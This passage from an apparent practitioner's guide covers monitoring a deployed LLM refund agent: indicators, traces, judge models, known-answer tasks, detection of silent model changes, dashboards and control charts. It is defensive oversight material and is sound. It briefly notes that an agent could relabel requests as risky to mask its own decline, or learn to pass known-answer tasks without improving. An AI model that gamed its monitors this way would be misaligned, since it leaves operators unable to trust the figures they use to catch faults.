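These results do not rule out early warning for agents in general. The models were small or old, the tasks had exact answers, and the second experiment had a complete set of scores only for GPT-4o-mini. Şenol did not test measures of the model's uncertainty, and monitors that read the steps of a single run have had some success elsewhere. But the formula applies to any model. Şenol recommends monitoring across conversations, or comparing the agent's answer with one from a fresh query without the history. Operators should also keep the state of a task, such as an account balance, in a verified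 store outside the conversation.

### Why a good indicator decays

An indicator that passes the replay can still become useless later. One cause is that people start to optimize it, an effect often called Goodhart's law. If the retailer rewarded its team for fewer steps per run, the team could instruct the agent to skip the order lookup, which would lower the step count but make refunds worse. Anthropic's third change to Claude Code is a near example. To make the agent less wordy, the company told it to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests showed no harm, but a broader set later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days. Once a team shortens replies on purpose, reply length is poor evidence of how well the agent is working.

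An indicator can also move because the work or the users have changed. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code interrupted it in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users more often let the agent work without approving each action and step in when something needs correcting. If a company's staff all started using the agent in January, interruptions could nearly double by summer without any decline in the quality of the agent's work.

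Finally, a repair can break the link between the indicator and the harm. If the retailer changes the payment system to reject any refund without an order lookup, missing lookups no longer lead to losses, and an alarm on them would stop the agent needlessly. Switching models can also break the link. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that coding agents that spent more of their steps on testing generally solved more tasks, but one agent solved 78% with almost no testing. An operator who switched to that agent would see testing drop sharply and might wrongly conclude that quality had fallen.

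The retailer should therefore repeat the replay whenever it changes the model, the instructions or a tool. It can also compare each day's indicators with the true losses, which are known 14 days later. That is too late to stop a decline, but it lets the retailer check whether the indicators still predict declines.

### Monitoring by capability

An operator with several agents could pool their results to get more data. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for hospitals, which may use one language model for dozens of tasks. A hospital would group tasks by the capability they share, such as summarizing or translating, and monitor each group instead of each task. In the paper's hypothetical example, three summarizing tasks each show a few cases of missing information, too few to stand out. Pooling the cases reveals that the model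 drops information when the input is too long, and one fix repairs all three tasks.

There is some evidence that an agent's failures depend more on its model than on the surrounding software. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, two coding agents with the same model but different software had the same outcome on 71–93% of tasks. Agents with the same software but different models had the same outcome on 47–88%. Strong agents often have the same outcome because they solve most tasks, so these figures somewhat overstate the model's influence.

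The Claude Code decline is a counterexample, because pooling Claude Code's results with other companies' results would have made the decline harder to detect. Anthropic found all three causes in the product's own settings, code and instructions, and other companies' agents that reached the same models directly were unaffected. Kellogg and colleagues themselves advise checking that a failure comes from the model and not from the system around it. They acknowledge that nobody has a complete list of capabilities, that many of the measures still need human review, and that very risky uses will probably need separate monitoring.

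Suppose the retailer runs three agents that all read order records, each with 200 graded results a day and a normal fault rate of 4%. Pooling the 600 grades lowers the smallest detectable rise from 3.9 to 2.1 percentage points, so a shared fault that raised all three rates to 6.5% would show up within a day. But if only the refund agent's rate doubled, the pooled rate would rise by just 1.3 points, and the pooled alarm would probably not go off. The retailer would need to track the refund agent's own count as well as the pooled one and accept false alarms from both.

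## Collecting the signals and laying out the dashboard

The replay left the retailer with two indicators: the number of faults in the daily sample and the number of payments made without an order lookup. To calculate them every day, the retailer needs a trace of each run and a way to grade the refunds. It also has to match the true losses, which arrive two weeks later, to the runs that caused them.

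### What a trace must record

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, so that different tools can read the same records. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives standard names to many of the fields an agent's trace needs.

| What to record | Use for the refund agent | In the conventions? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation ID | Groups the steps of one request | Yes |
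| Order number and payment ID | Links a later loss to its run | No, the retailer adds them |
| Agent version | Shows which release made the refund | Yes |
| Model requested and model that replied | Shows when the two differ | Yes |
| Tokens used, errors, reason the model stopped | Gives cost per run and failed steps | Yes |
| Instructions, messages and tool results | Shows what the agent had read when it paid | Optional |

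The optional fields matter most for grading. Sunny Dubey found in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* that monitors cannot detect corrupted data if the trace omits what the tools returned. Removing the model's token probabilities made almost no difference. The conventions leave out message contents by default because these often include personal data. The retailer therefore has to switch them on, strip out what graders don't need, limit who can read the rest, and keep it for longer than the 14 days that losses take to appear.

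The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists a version that renamed the field for the model's supplier. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* now contains only a notice that the work has moved to a separate repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026 and reports that the new repository had no official release by August 21. An operator can use the conventions now, but should pin the version and test its charts before upgrading, because a chart that queries the old field name will miss the new records.

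### Sampling runs and adding late results

At 2,000 runs a day, the retailer can keep every trace, and it should, because nobody knows in advance which refund will become a loss. An operator with millions of runs may have to discard some traces. To keep the traces of all failed runs, its software has to decide after each run ends, because the supplier and the requested model can be recorded at the start but a failure can't.

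Grading costs more than storage, so staff grade only 200 refunds. They could choose these at random or favor risky ones. Suppose 200 of the day's 2,000 requests are risky, perhaps because the courier has no record of the return, and the agent gets 22% of these wrong but only 2% of the other 1,800. That makes the usual 80 faults. A random sample would contain about 8 of them. If staff graded 100 risky requests and 100 ordinary ones, they would find about 24, three times as many examples to learn from. But the fault rate in that sample would be 12%, so to recover the true rate, the retailer has to weight each group by its share of all requests: 0.1 × 22% + 0.9 × 2% = 4%.

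The risk-weighted sample is worse at detecting a decline in ordinary requests. If all 80 extra faults occurred in ordinary requests, a random sample would contain 8 more faults than usual, but the risk-weighted sample would contain only 4 or 5 more. It also depends on what the retailer considers risky, and a new kind of fault may occur in other requests. The retailer therefore bases its alarm on 200 random refunds. Staff grade a further 50 risky refunds to find faults to fix, and they count those faults separately.

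When a loss reaches the accounts, the retailer can use the payment ID to identify the run. It should plot the loss on the date of the refund, not the date the loss arrived. Otherwise, a decline that began on March 2 would seem to begin on March 16, and the team might blame whatever it changed that day. The conventions help by defining a standard record for evaluation results, which can attach a score and an explanation to the graded response.

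Labels that arrive gradually cause a different error. Suppose a normal day's refusals eventually lead to 20 reopened cases, half of them within a week. If wrongful refusals double, the day will lead to 40 reopened cases, but only 20 will have arrived after a week, so the day will look normal. The retailer can avoid this by comparing days at the same age, since 20 cases after one week is twice the usual 10.

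### Three ways to grade without waiting

**Fixed rules** are the fastest way to grade, because ordinary code can check all 2,000 refunds within seconds. It can confirm that the agent looked up the order, that the refund does not exceed the price paid, and that the amount matches what the agent promised the customer. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) applies such rules to agents that write data-processing code. One rule gives a warning when a step discards at least 30% of the rows in a table and a critical alert at 90%. Code that wrongly discards most of a table can run without an error message, so the rule catches a failure that error counts miss.

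Dubey tested two rules for agents that report a total. The first recalculated the total from the tool results, and the second confirmed that the agent had made every required tool call. Together they caught 96% of failed runs and flagged none of 63 sound ones, while a statistical monitor caught 54% and wrongly flagged 17%. Dubey had written the rules after inspecting those failures, so a later trial on 120 new runs was a fairer test. In that trial, the rules caught 93% of the failures and flagged none of 64 sound runs. With so few sound runs, the true rate of false flags could still be as high as 4.6%, or 88 a day for the refund agent. Rules also can't detect data that are wrong but plausible, so if the order database lists the wrong price, they will pass a refund that matches it.

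**A judge model** is a language model that grades another model's work. It can assess things that are hard to put into code, such as whether a customer's explanation meets the terms of sale. Dubey tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge on 161 prompts. It caught 54.8% of failures and wrongly flagged 5.2% of sound work, whereas Dubey's plan for using it had assumed 90% and 2%. It caught all 21 cases in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those with corrupted data. Newer models may do better, but an operator should measure its own judge before relying on such figures.

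A judge also needs to see the right evidence. *trajectory-judge* (2026) planted faults in the runs of a simulated support desk and gave a judge only the request and the final reply. For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, the judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the same runs just as often without the fault, so it was not detecting the faults. When the judge saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all the faulty runs and none of the originals. An agent that pays a refund without a lookup may still send the customer a good reply, so the retailer's judge should read the whole trace.

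**Human review** is the standard operators measure the other two methods against, but it is slow. Reviewing 200 refunds a day at three minutes each takes ten hours of staff time. Reviewers also disagree, as Zhang and Esposito's job-interview data showed, so two people should grade some of the same refunds without seeing each other's verdicts.

### How a judge's errors distort the fault rate

A judge's flags include the faults it catches and the sound refunds it flags by mistake:

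flagged share = fault rate × catch rate + (1 − fault rate) × false-flag rate

With the error rates Dubey measured, the refund agent's figures would be:

- Normal service: 0.04 × 0.548 + 0.96 × 0.052 = 7.2%
- After the decline: 0.08 × 0.548 + 0.92 × 0.052 = 9.2%

The true rate has doubled, but the judge's figure has risen by only about a quarter. On a normal day, the judge would flag about 144 of the 2,000 refunds, and 100 of those flags would be wrong. If the judge graded only as many refunds as the staff do, the smaller rise would take longer to detect. But the judge can grade every refund. Its daily count would then rise from 144 to 183, when chance usually moves it by only about 12 either way.

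Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, reverse this distortion with a formula that dates from 1978. Written for faults, it is:

fault rate = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

For the refund agent, (7.2 − 5.2) / (54.8 − 5.2) gives back a true fault rate of 4%. This result depends heavily on the false-flag rate, which Dubey's small test could only place between 2% and 13%. At 2%, a flagged share of 7.2% would mean a true fault rate of nearly 10%. At 13%, the formula gives a negative number. A change in the flagged share is easier to interpret. If the catch rate stays at 54.8% and the false-flag rate stays constant anywhere in that range, a two-point rise in flags implies that the fault rate rose by between 3.8 and 4.8 points.

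A judge's accuracy may change when the agent's model changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, scored judges by their catch rate minus their false-flag rate, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 when grading one model and 0.09 when grading another. In one comparison, applying the first model's correction for judge error to both models produced a high-confidence estimate that the better model was worse. A similar error could affect the refund agent's results. If a new model wrote longer replies and the judge's false-flag rate rose from 5.2% to 7.3%, the flagged share would reach 9.2% with no change in the fault rate.

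The retailer can keep checking its judge by having it grade the same 200 random refunds that staff grade each day. Ten days would give about 1,920 sound refunds and 80 faulty ones, enough to estimate the false-flag rate to within one percentage point but the catch rate only to within 11 points. Whenever the retailer changes the judge, the agent's model or the instructions to either, it should restart the count and rely on the staff's grades until the new figures are ready.

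Staff grades are also still the better guide to how high the fault rate is. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than people grading the same number of cases. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, met the condition, though one did on an easier benchmark. By their formula, a judge with Dubey's error rates would need about six times as many human labels as direct grading to estimate the refund agent's fault rate equally well.

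### Known-answer tasks

Real requests vary from day to day, so a rise in faults may come from a change in what customers ask for. Known-answer tasks remove this uncertainty because the requests stay the same. Every hour, the retailer sends the live agent test requests with agreed outcomes, such as refusing a return 45 days after delivery when the terms allow 30. The requests come from test accounts that can't receive money. If the agent has refused that return for months and now approves it, something in the agent, its tools or its model has changed.

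With 20 such tasks, a change that makes the agent fail one of them every time will show up within the hour, but a decline in some other kind of request won't show up at all. The tasks should therefore cover each common request type and past faults. Staff must also update them when the terms of sale change, and the team shouldn't use them to tune the agent, or it may learn to pass the test without getting better at refunds.

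Frequent testing can be expensive. DailyBench, a public project, ran a set of benchmark questions on five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. That cost may be trivial for a retailer that loses $4,800 a day to faulty refunds, but less so for someone monitoring hundreds of models.

### Detecting silent changes in a supplier's model

A supplier can change the model behind an agent without telling its customers. The trace records the names of both the model that the agent requested and the model that replied, so it can show a change only if the name changes too.

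*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap test for such changes. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and some suppliers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The test sends the letter "x", asks for a single token in reply and records these numbers. They vary slightly between identical requests, so the test averages them over many requests and compares the averages from two periods. It can detect a single extra step of training.

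The researchers ran this test hourly for more than four months on 189 endpoints (addresses at which a supplier serves a particular model) from ten providers. They compared each set of 24 hourly readings with the previous 24 and raised an alarm only for shifts far outside an endpoint's usual variation. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year per endpoint, compared with $146 for a method that compares longer replies and $332 for one that asks 100 algebra questions. On models the researchers had deliberately altered, this test was also the most accurate of the three, with an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the longer replies and 0.878 for the algebra questions.

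The researchers could not confirm that the alarms reflected model changes, because they had no record of when providers changed their models. They asked four providers about suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two said it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and a shift in probabilities does not show whether the answers got better or worse. One alarm probably came from a superficial change in how the provider converted tokens to text. The test also needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

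*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model from its replies alone. The method uses prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to begin its reply with either of two tokens, because a tiny change in the model can then change which one it favors. Monitoring 53 endpoints for 23 days revealed eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Such tests are worth running because suppliers don't always notice their own faults. The paper cites bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to one model at their peak.

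An alarm from either test is a reason to run the known-answer tasks at once and grade more refunds that day, but it is a weak reason to halt the agent, since the new model may be better. Performance can also decline without triggering either test. Both tests query the model directly, so they would have missed the 2026 decline in Claude Code, which came from the product built around the model.

### A dashboard for the refund agent

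The manager should be able to tell from the top of the screen whether the agent may keep paying refunds and whether the figures are complete enough to decide. Diagnosis comes lower down:

| Position | Contents | Updated |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Whether the agent is paying or paused; time of the last trace; grades received out of 200 | Every minute |
| Second | Faults in the random sample, with the alarm line at 15; estimated extra loss against the $15,000 limit | Daily |
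| Third | Payments without an order lookup; total paid out | Hourly |
| Fourth | Known-answer results; judge's flagged share; suspected model changes | Hourly |
| Fifth | Breakdowns; tool errors; response times; cost per run | Hourly |
| Bottom | True losses, by date of refund | Daily, 14 days late |

The estimated loss converts the number of faults in the sample into dollars. Each fault above the usual 8 represents ten extra faulty refunds, or $600, so 15 faults suggest an extra loss of $4,200 that day. Chance alone moves the daily estimate by about $1,700 in either direction, and the chart should show that range.

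Useful breakdowns include request type, refund size, sales channel, and the versions of the agent and its model. Suppose damaged goods make up a tenth of requests, and their fault rate jumps from 4% to 44% while nothing else changes. The overall rate doubles to 8%, as it would if the rate had doubled for every type, but the breakdown by request type shows the team that the increase comes from damaged goods. Breakdowns make poor alarms, though, because twenty charts that each have a 5% daily chance of a false alarm would produce about one false alarm a day.

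The retailer should use vertical lines on every chart to mark changes to the model, the instructions, the tools and the terms of sale, as well as sales events and suspected supplier changes. It should also mark changes to the measuring process, such as a new judge or grader. Otherwise, a stricter grader's first week could look like a decline in the agent's performance.

Missing data must raise an alarm because they can make a bad day look normal. If the fault rate doubles but staff grade only 100 refunds, they will find about 8 faults, the same as on an ordinary day. If a software update renames a field, the count of payments without a lookup may drop to zero, which looks like a perfect record. The dashboard should leave a gap where it has no data. The retailer can also set an alarm for late grades and compare the payment system's own count of refunds with the number of traces that contain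 a payment. The comparison should run on separate software so that a failure in the trace pipeline can't stop it.

### What a platform offers by default

Salesforce's *Agentforce Studio's New Health Monitoring Tool Aims to Catch 'Silent Failures'* announces a dashboard for companies that build agents on its platform, initially as a closed beta. The dashboard tracks three core metrics: the share of responses that fail because of an action or model error, the average response time, and the share of sessions that the agent hands to a person. The metrics update every five minutes, and users can filter them by channel or agent type and set their own thresholds. When a metric crosses its threshold, the system sends an email, then by default waits 30 minutes before sending another. Staff can open the session traces behind an alert to find the step that failed.

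Five-minute readings would reveal a broken payment tool long before the retailer's daily sample could. But none of the three metrics measures whether the agent made the right decision. Salesforce uses "silent failures" for rising errors, delays and handovers that nobody has noticed, whereas Pandey and Singh use the term for wrong results that the system reports as successes. If the refund agent started paying customers who were owed nothing, handovers might even fall, because the agent would be approving requests it used to pass to staff. The retailer would still have to add the graded sample, the known-answer tasks and the true losses itself.

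## Setting the alarm threshold

The retailer's alarm line is at 15 faults in a sample of 200. A lower line would detect a decline sooner but halt a healthy agent more often. To compare the options, let q be the chance that one day's count reaches the line. The average wait for an alarm is then 1/q days. If the true fault rate is still 4%, that figure is the time between false alarms, and if the rate has risen to 6% or 8%, it is the detection delay. The binomial distribution gives q in each case:

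| Alarm at | Days between false alarms | Average delay at 8% | Caught within two days at 8% | Average delay at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 faults | 17 | 1.2 days | 97% | 2.4 days |
| 15 faults | 66 | 1.6 days | 87% | 4.5 days |
| 17 faults | 330 | 2.3 days | 68% | 10.6 days |
| 19 faults | 2,100 | 4.0 days | 44% | 30 days |

A delay of one day means the alarm comes on the first evening of the decline. The retailer needs it by the second evening to leave 13 hours for the manager and the payment queue. The replay results fit the table. The line at 15 gave three false alarms in 180 quiet days, compared with a predicted 2.7, and caught five of six declines in time, compared with a predicted 5.2.

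Lowering the line from 17 to 15 adds four or five false alarms a year, but the alarm for a doubled fault rate sounds about 18 hours sooner on average, which saves about $3,600 per decline. If the agent declines three times a year, the lower line saves more than it costs as long as each false alarm costs less than about $2,400 in staff time and delayed refunds.

These rules use only the latest day's scores. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) gives the general form, in which an operator calculates a statistic from all the scores so far and raises the alarm the first time it exceeds a limit set to control false alarms. Factories have used several such statistics for decades, and the best choice depends on the size of the decline.

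### Three control charts

**The Shewhart chart** is the oldest. Walter Shewhart devised it in the 1920s for factories that made telephone equipment. It compares each new reading with a fixed limit, usually three standard deviations from the normal average:

limit = μ₀ + 3σ

For a count of faults, μ₀ is np and σ is √(np(1 − p)), where n is the sample size and p the normal fault rate. The refund agent has an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 2.77, so the limit is 16.3 and the alarm goes off at 17 faults. The chart uses only the current count, so it treats 14 faults today the same way whether yesterday's count was 13 or 6.

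**The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA)** blends each reading with the earlier ones:

zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁

Here xₜ is today's count and λ, between 0 and 1, is its weight. After the first few days, the upper limit is μ₀ + Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ)), where L is usually about 3. S. W. Roberts introduced this chart in 1959. Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* explains that the chart becomes a Shewhart chart when λ is 1 and performs much like a CUSUM when λ is near 0. With λ = 0.25 and L = 3, the refund agent's limit is 11.1.

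**The cumulative sum (CUSUM)**, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the excess over a reference value k and never falls below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k), with an alarm when Sₜ ≥ h

In *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) recommends setting k halfway between the normal average and the level the operator wants to detect. To detect a rise from 8 faults to 12, the retailer sets k = 10. It also sets h = 10, which gives a false alarm about every 400 days. ISO's *Control charts* (2021) provides guidance for both counts like these and measurements.

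Suppose the fault rate has risen to 6% and the next four samples contain 12, 13, 11 and 14 faults:

| Day | Faults (Shewhart alarm at 17) | EWMA (alarm above 11.1) | CUSUM (alarm at 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 9.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 13 | 10.0 | 5 |
| 3 | 11 | 10.3 | 6 |
| 4 | 14 | 11.2, alarm | 10, alarm |

Four fairly bad days in a row look alarming even when no single day does. On average, the CUSUM detects a rise to 6% in 5.5 days, compared with 10.6 for the Shewhart chart. At 6%, the retailer loses an extra $2,400 a day. Including the 13 hours for the manager and the queue, the average loss is about $14,400 with the CUSUM and $26,700 with the Shewhart chart, so only the CUSUM keeps it under $15,000.

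The two charts detect a rise to 8% equally fast. Both take 2.3 days on average and raise the alarm by the second evening in 68% of cases, so they would miss the retailer's deadline for about one doubling in three.

The retailer could grade more refunds. If it graded 400 a day and set the alarm threshold at 28 faults, it would get a false alarm about once every 290 days and catch 96% of doublings by the second evening. The grading would take 20 hours of staff time a day instead of 10.

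Grading a second sample only when the first looks bad takes less staff time. If the first 200 refunds contain 15 or more faults, staff grade another 200 from the same day, and the agent stops if those contain 11 or more. False halts still happen about once a year, as with a threshold of 17, but the rule catches 84% of doublings within two days instead of 68%. In normal service, staff grade the extra sample only about once every two months. Five people can finish it in two hours, which fits within the 14 spare hours in the retailer's plan.

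This rule also doesn't use earlier results, so the retailer should run the CUSUM beside it to detect smaller declines. Software teams combine short and long windows in burn-rate alerts for a similar reason.

A CUSUM can also start above zero when a decline seems more likely than usual, for example just after a restart. JMP's *Statistical Details for Average Run Length* (2026) calls this a head start and traces the method to Lucas and Crosier in 1982. If the retailer restarts the sum at 5, the average delay for an agent that is still at 8% falls from 2.3 days to 1.4. However, a healthy agent then has about a 5% chance of setting off the alarm before the sum first returns to zero.

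### How much each grade contributes

No choice of chart can make up for uninformative data. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, uses a result by Gary Lorden that gives the shortest possible delay when false alarms are very rare:

delay ≈ ln(γ) / D

Here γ is the average number of observations between false alarms, and D is the information that each observation provides about the change. For a fault rate that rises from p₀ to p₁:

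D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

The formula is too rough to predict the refund agent's delay in days, but it is useful for comparisons. A staff grade provides 0.0163 units of information about a rise from 4% to 8%, but only 0.0045 about a rise from 4% to 6%, so the smaller rise takes nearly four times as long to detect. Because of the logarithm in the formula, making false alarms ten times rarer only adds a fixed amount to the delay.

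The formula also shows how much the judge model's mistakes slow detection. With the error rates from *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, the judge flags 7.2% of refunds in normal service and 9.2% after the fault rate doubles. Each of its grades provides 0.0027 units, a sixth of what a staff grade provides. If the judge graded 200 refunds a day, a CUSUM with k = 16 and h = 18 would raise about one false alarm a year and take about eight days to detect the doubling. That is about five days longer than the three-day allowance, and the extra loss by then would be $38,400.

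The judge would have to grade about 1,200 refunds a day to match the staff's sample of 200, but it can grade all 2,000. A simple threshold of 177 flags a day would then give about one false alarm a year and catch 91% of doublings by the second evening. This is better than the staff's sample does with a threshold of 17, as long as the judge itself doesn't change.

Itkin studied how quickly a monitor can detect a much faster change, when a model starts to make things up as it writes. The theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. Itkin's best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases they caught, which were under a third of the total. With the missed cases included, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. A supplier who advertises a short detection delay should also say what share of declines its monitor detects.

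*You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies CUSUM to the companies that host language models. In the study, the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored between 40% and 75% on math problems depending on which company ran it. The study's software tests a cheap provider on each type of task before sending it any customers' requests. It then runs a CUSUM on the provider's graded answers and stops using the provider when the sum reaches ln(100), or about 4.6. When the drop in accuracy is small, the expected detection delay grows with the inverse square of the drop, consistent with the refund agent's figures.

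In replays of recorded answers, testing every provider once per 400 requests let 14.3% of requests go to a provider below the quality floor. When He and colleagues added continuous monitoring to the scheduled tests, the share fell to 0.3–0.5%. But an alarm threshold of ln(100) guarantees only that false alarms will be at least 100 graded answers apart on average, and a busy service could reach that number in minutes.

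No provider declined during the live trial, which lasted 36 hours and 538 requests, so the CUSUM has yet to catch a real decline. During the trial, the software sometimes withdrew sound providers based on very few answers, so He and colleagues raised the minimum sample from 12 to 20 and allowed for sampling error.

In another simulation, a biased grader passed 90% of a declining provider's wrong answers, and 37% of requests went to a provider below the floor. Scoring the test questions against known answers barely helped, because the provider declined after it had passed them. Auditing 5% of live answers as well reduced the share to 7%.

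### Why looking every day inflates false alarms

Many teams run an ordinary significance test each day and act when p falls below 0.05, instead of setting a control limit. This limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% per test, but if the retailer tests each day's sample separately, the chance of at least one false alarm reaches 51% after 14 days. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that someone who tests daily for a year will almost certainly see a false alarm even if the model never changes.

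If the retailer pools each new sample with the earlier ones and tests the total, the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly, because successive tests share most of their data. But it still reaches about 14% after five tests and 19% after ten, and it keeps growing.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured the effect on a judge model. A standard test on a rolling window, repeated with each new observation, raised an alarm in 75% of the runs on one dataset and 67% on another, although nothing had changed in any of them. When Li introduced a change, the test raised an alarm before the change in 16 of 60 runs on the first dataset and 10 of 60 on the second.

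Medical researchers faced this problem early, because the committees that monitor clinical trials look at results several times and may stop a trial that shows clear benefit or harm. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a solution in 1979 that demands much stronger evidence at the early looks. With five equally spaced looks and a 5% overall error rate, the difference between the two groups must exceed these numbers of standard errors:

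| Look | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien–Fleming boundary | 4.56 | 3.23 | 2.63 | 2.28 | 2.04 |

The last look is hardly stricter than a single test, which would require 1.96. The boundary requires the committee to fix the number and timing of its looks in advance. In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed that restriction by treating the 5% as a budget. Researchers using their method choose a function that sets how much of the budget they may have spent by the time a given fraction of the data has arrived. With the function that imitates O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, they have spent only about 0.6 of the 5 percentage points when half the data has arrived, however many looks they have taken.

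Both methods need a planned end, so they work for comparing old and new instructions over two weeks, but not for monitoring an agent that may run for years.

### E-values

A newer method lets an operator look at any time, with no planned end. An e-value is a number that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 as long as nothing has changed. It works like the payoff from a fair bet against the agent's good health. The retailer could start with a stake of 1, multiply it by 0.08/0.04 = 2 for each faulty refund and by 0.92/0.96 = 0.958 for each sound one. At the normal fault rate, the bet makes no profit on average:

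0.04 × 2 + 0.96 × 0.958 = 1

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the probability of the running product of such bets ever reaching 1/α is at most α. If the retailer raises the alarm when the product reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm over the agent's whole lifetime is therefore at most 5%, however often staff check. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) notes that they can check after each prediction, at the end of a shift or whenever an outside event prompts them to. *E-valuator* (2025) applies the same idea to the steps of a single run.

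The simple version can be seriously slow to detect a rise in faults after a run of normal days. A normal day with 8 faults divides the stake by about 14, while a day with 16 faults multiplies it by about 26. After ten normal days, almost none of the stake remains, and if the fault rate then doubled, it would take about eight days just to restore the original stake.

A CUSUM avoids this. If it adds up the logarithms of the same multipliers, it is the same bet, except that it resets the stake to 1 whenever the stake falls below 1. Because of these resets, Ville's guarantee no longer holds, and a CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm.

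Farran keeps the guarantee by spreading the stake over every possible starting day. Day t gets a share of 1/(t(t + 1)), and the shares add up to 1. A decline that begins later therefore has a smaller share staked on it. If the refund agent's fault rate doubles on day 365, that day's share has to grow about 2.7 million-fold to reach the alarm at 20. It grows 26-fold a day, so this takes four to five days, compared with 2.3 for the CUSUM. A retailer that has a three-day allowance and can accept one false alarm a year should therefore use the CUSUM. The lifetime guarantee is more useful where a false alarm would do great damage, for example by shutting down a hospital's system.

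Farran's monitor looks for changes in how well a model's stated probabilities match what happens, and it needs no baseline period. In simulations it detected about as many changes as the best of seven standard detectors, but it was much slower when a change affected only some kinds of input. Farran also warns that the evidence of a change fades, because the monitor gradually adds results from after the change to the data it uses for comparison.

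Li uses e-values to find out whether the agent or the judge has changed, which the retailer needs to know if it relies on the judge's 2,000 daily grades. The method sets aside a fixed set of items that people have already graded and has the judge grade them at regular intervals. The agent can't alter those items, so a shift in their scores must come from the judge. Li switched the judge from one Gemini model to another and gave the monitor no information about the switch. The e-values detected the change in 97% of runs on one dataset and 83% on the other, with false alarms in 3% of unchanged runs. A carefully calibrated method related to CUSUM detected it in only 8% and 40% of runs.

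The check has to run often enough. With 200 fixed items and a repeat grading after every fifth item of live traffic, Li's system correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 simulated judge changes on the first dataset. With 50 items and a repeat after every twentieth, it wrongly identified the product as the cause in 48 of 60, because the main alarm went off before enough repeat grades had come in. A retailer that acted on that result would halt a working agent and keep using the faulty judge.

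### When the mix of cases changes

The overall fault rate can rise even when the agent handles each kind of request as well as before. Suppose again that the agent gets 22% of risky requests wrong and 2% of ordinary ones. If a sale raises the share of risky requests from 10% to 20%, the overall rate rises from 4% to 0.2 × 22% + 0.8 × 2% = 6%, and the CUSUM will go off within about a week.

Surgeons have the same difficulty, since those who accept the sickest patients can expect more deaths. Two British inquiries made the problem urgent. One concluded that 30 to 35 more babies had died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary between 1991 and 1995 than would have died at a typical unit. The other identified 215 patients murdered by Harold Shipman, a family doctor. A doctor with many elderly patients will sign many death certificates, so a raw count could not show whether Shipman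 was killing his patients. Statisticians including David Spiegelhalter later applied risk-adjusted sequential tests to both sets of records.

Stefan Steiner and colleagues had published a risk-adjusted CUSUM for heart surgery in 2000. It gives each patient a predicted risk p, based on factors such as age and illness, and tests whether the odds of death have doubled. For the refund agent, p is the normal fault rate for that type of request, and each graded refund changes the sum as follows:

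- a faulty refund adds ln(2/(1 + p))
- a sound refund subtracts ln(1 + p)

A fault adds 0.67 to the sum if the request was ordinary and 0.49 if it was risky, because faults on risky requests are less surprising. A sound refund subtracts 0.02 if the request was ordinary and 0.20 if it was risky. During the sale, the extra faults and sound refunds on risky requests offset each other, so the sum doesn't drift upward.

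The retailer should use the courier's records to decide which requests are risky, because they are a safer basis than the agent's own judgment. An agent that began to label ordinary requests as risky would raise its own expected fault rate and hide a decline in its performance.

The adjusted chart should not replace the plain one either. The sale costs the retailer $2,400 a day in extra faulty refunds even though the agent is no worse than before. If only the plain chart triggers an alarm, rolling back the agent would not help, but sending risky requests to staff would.

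### Baselines that move and results that cluster

These calculations assume the retailer knows the normal rate, but ten days of grading measure it only to within about 0.9 percentage points. If the true rate is 4.5% rather than 4%, a Shewhart line at 17 gives a false alarm every three and a half months instead of every eleven. The retailer should set its limits from several months of quiet days if it has them.

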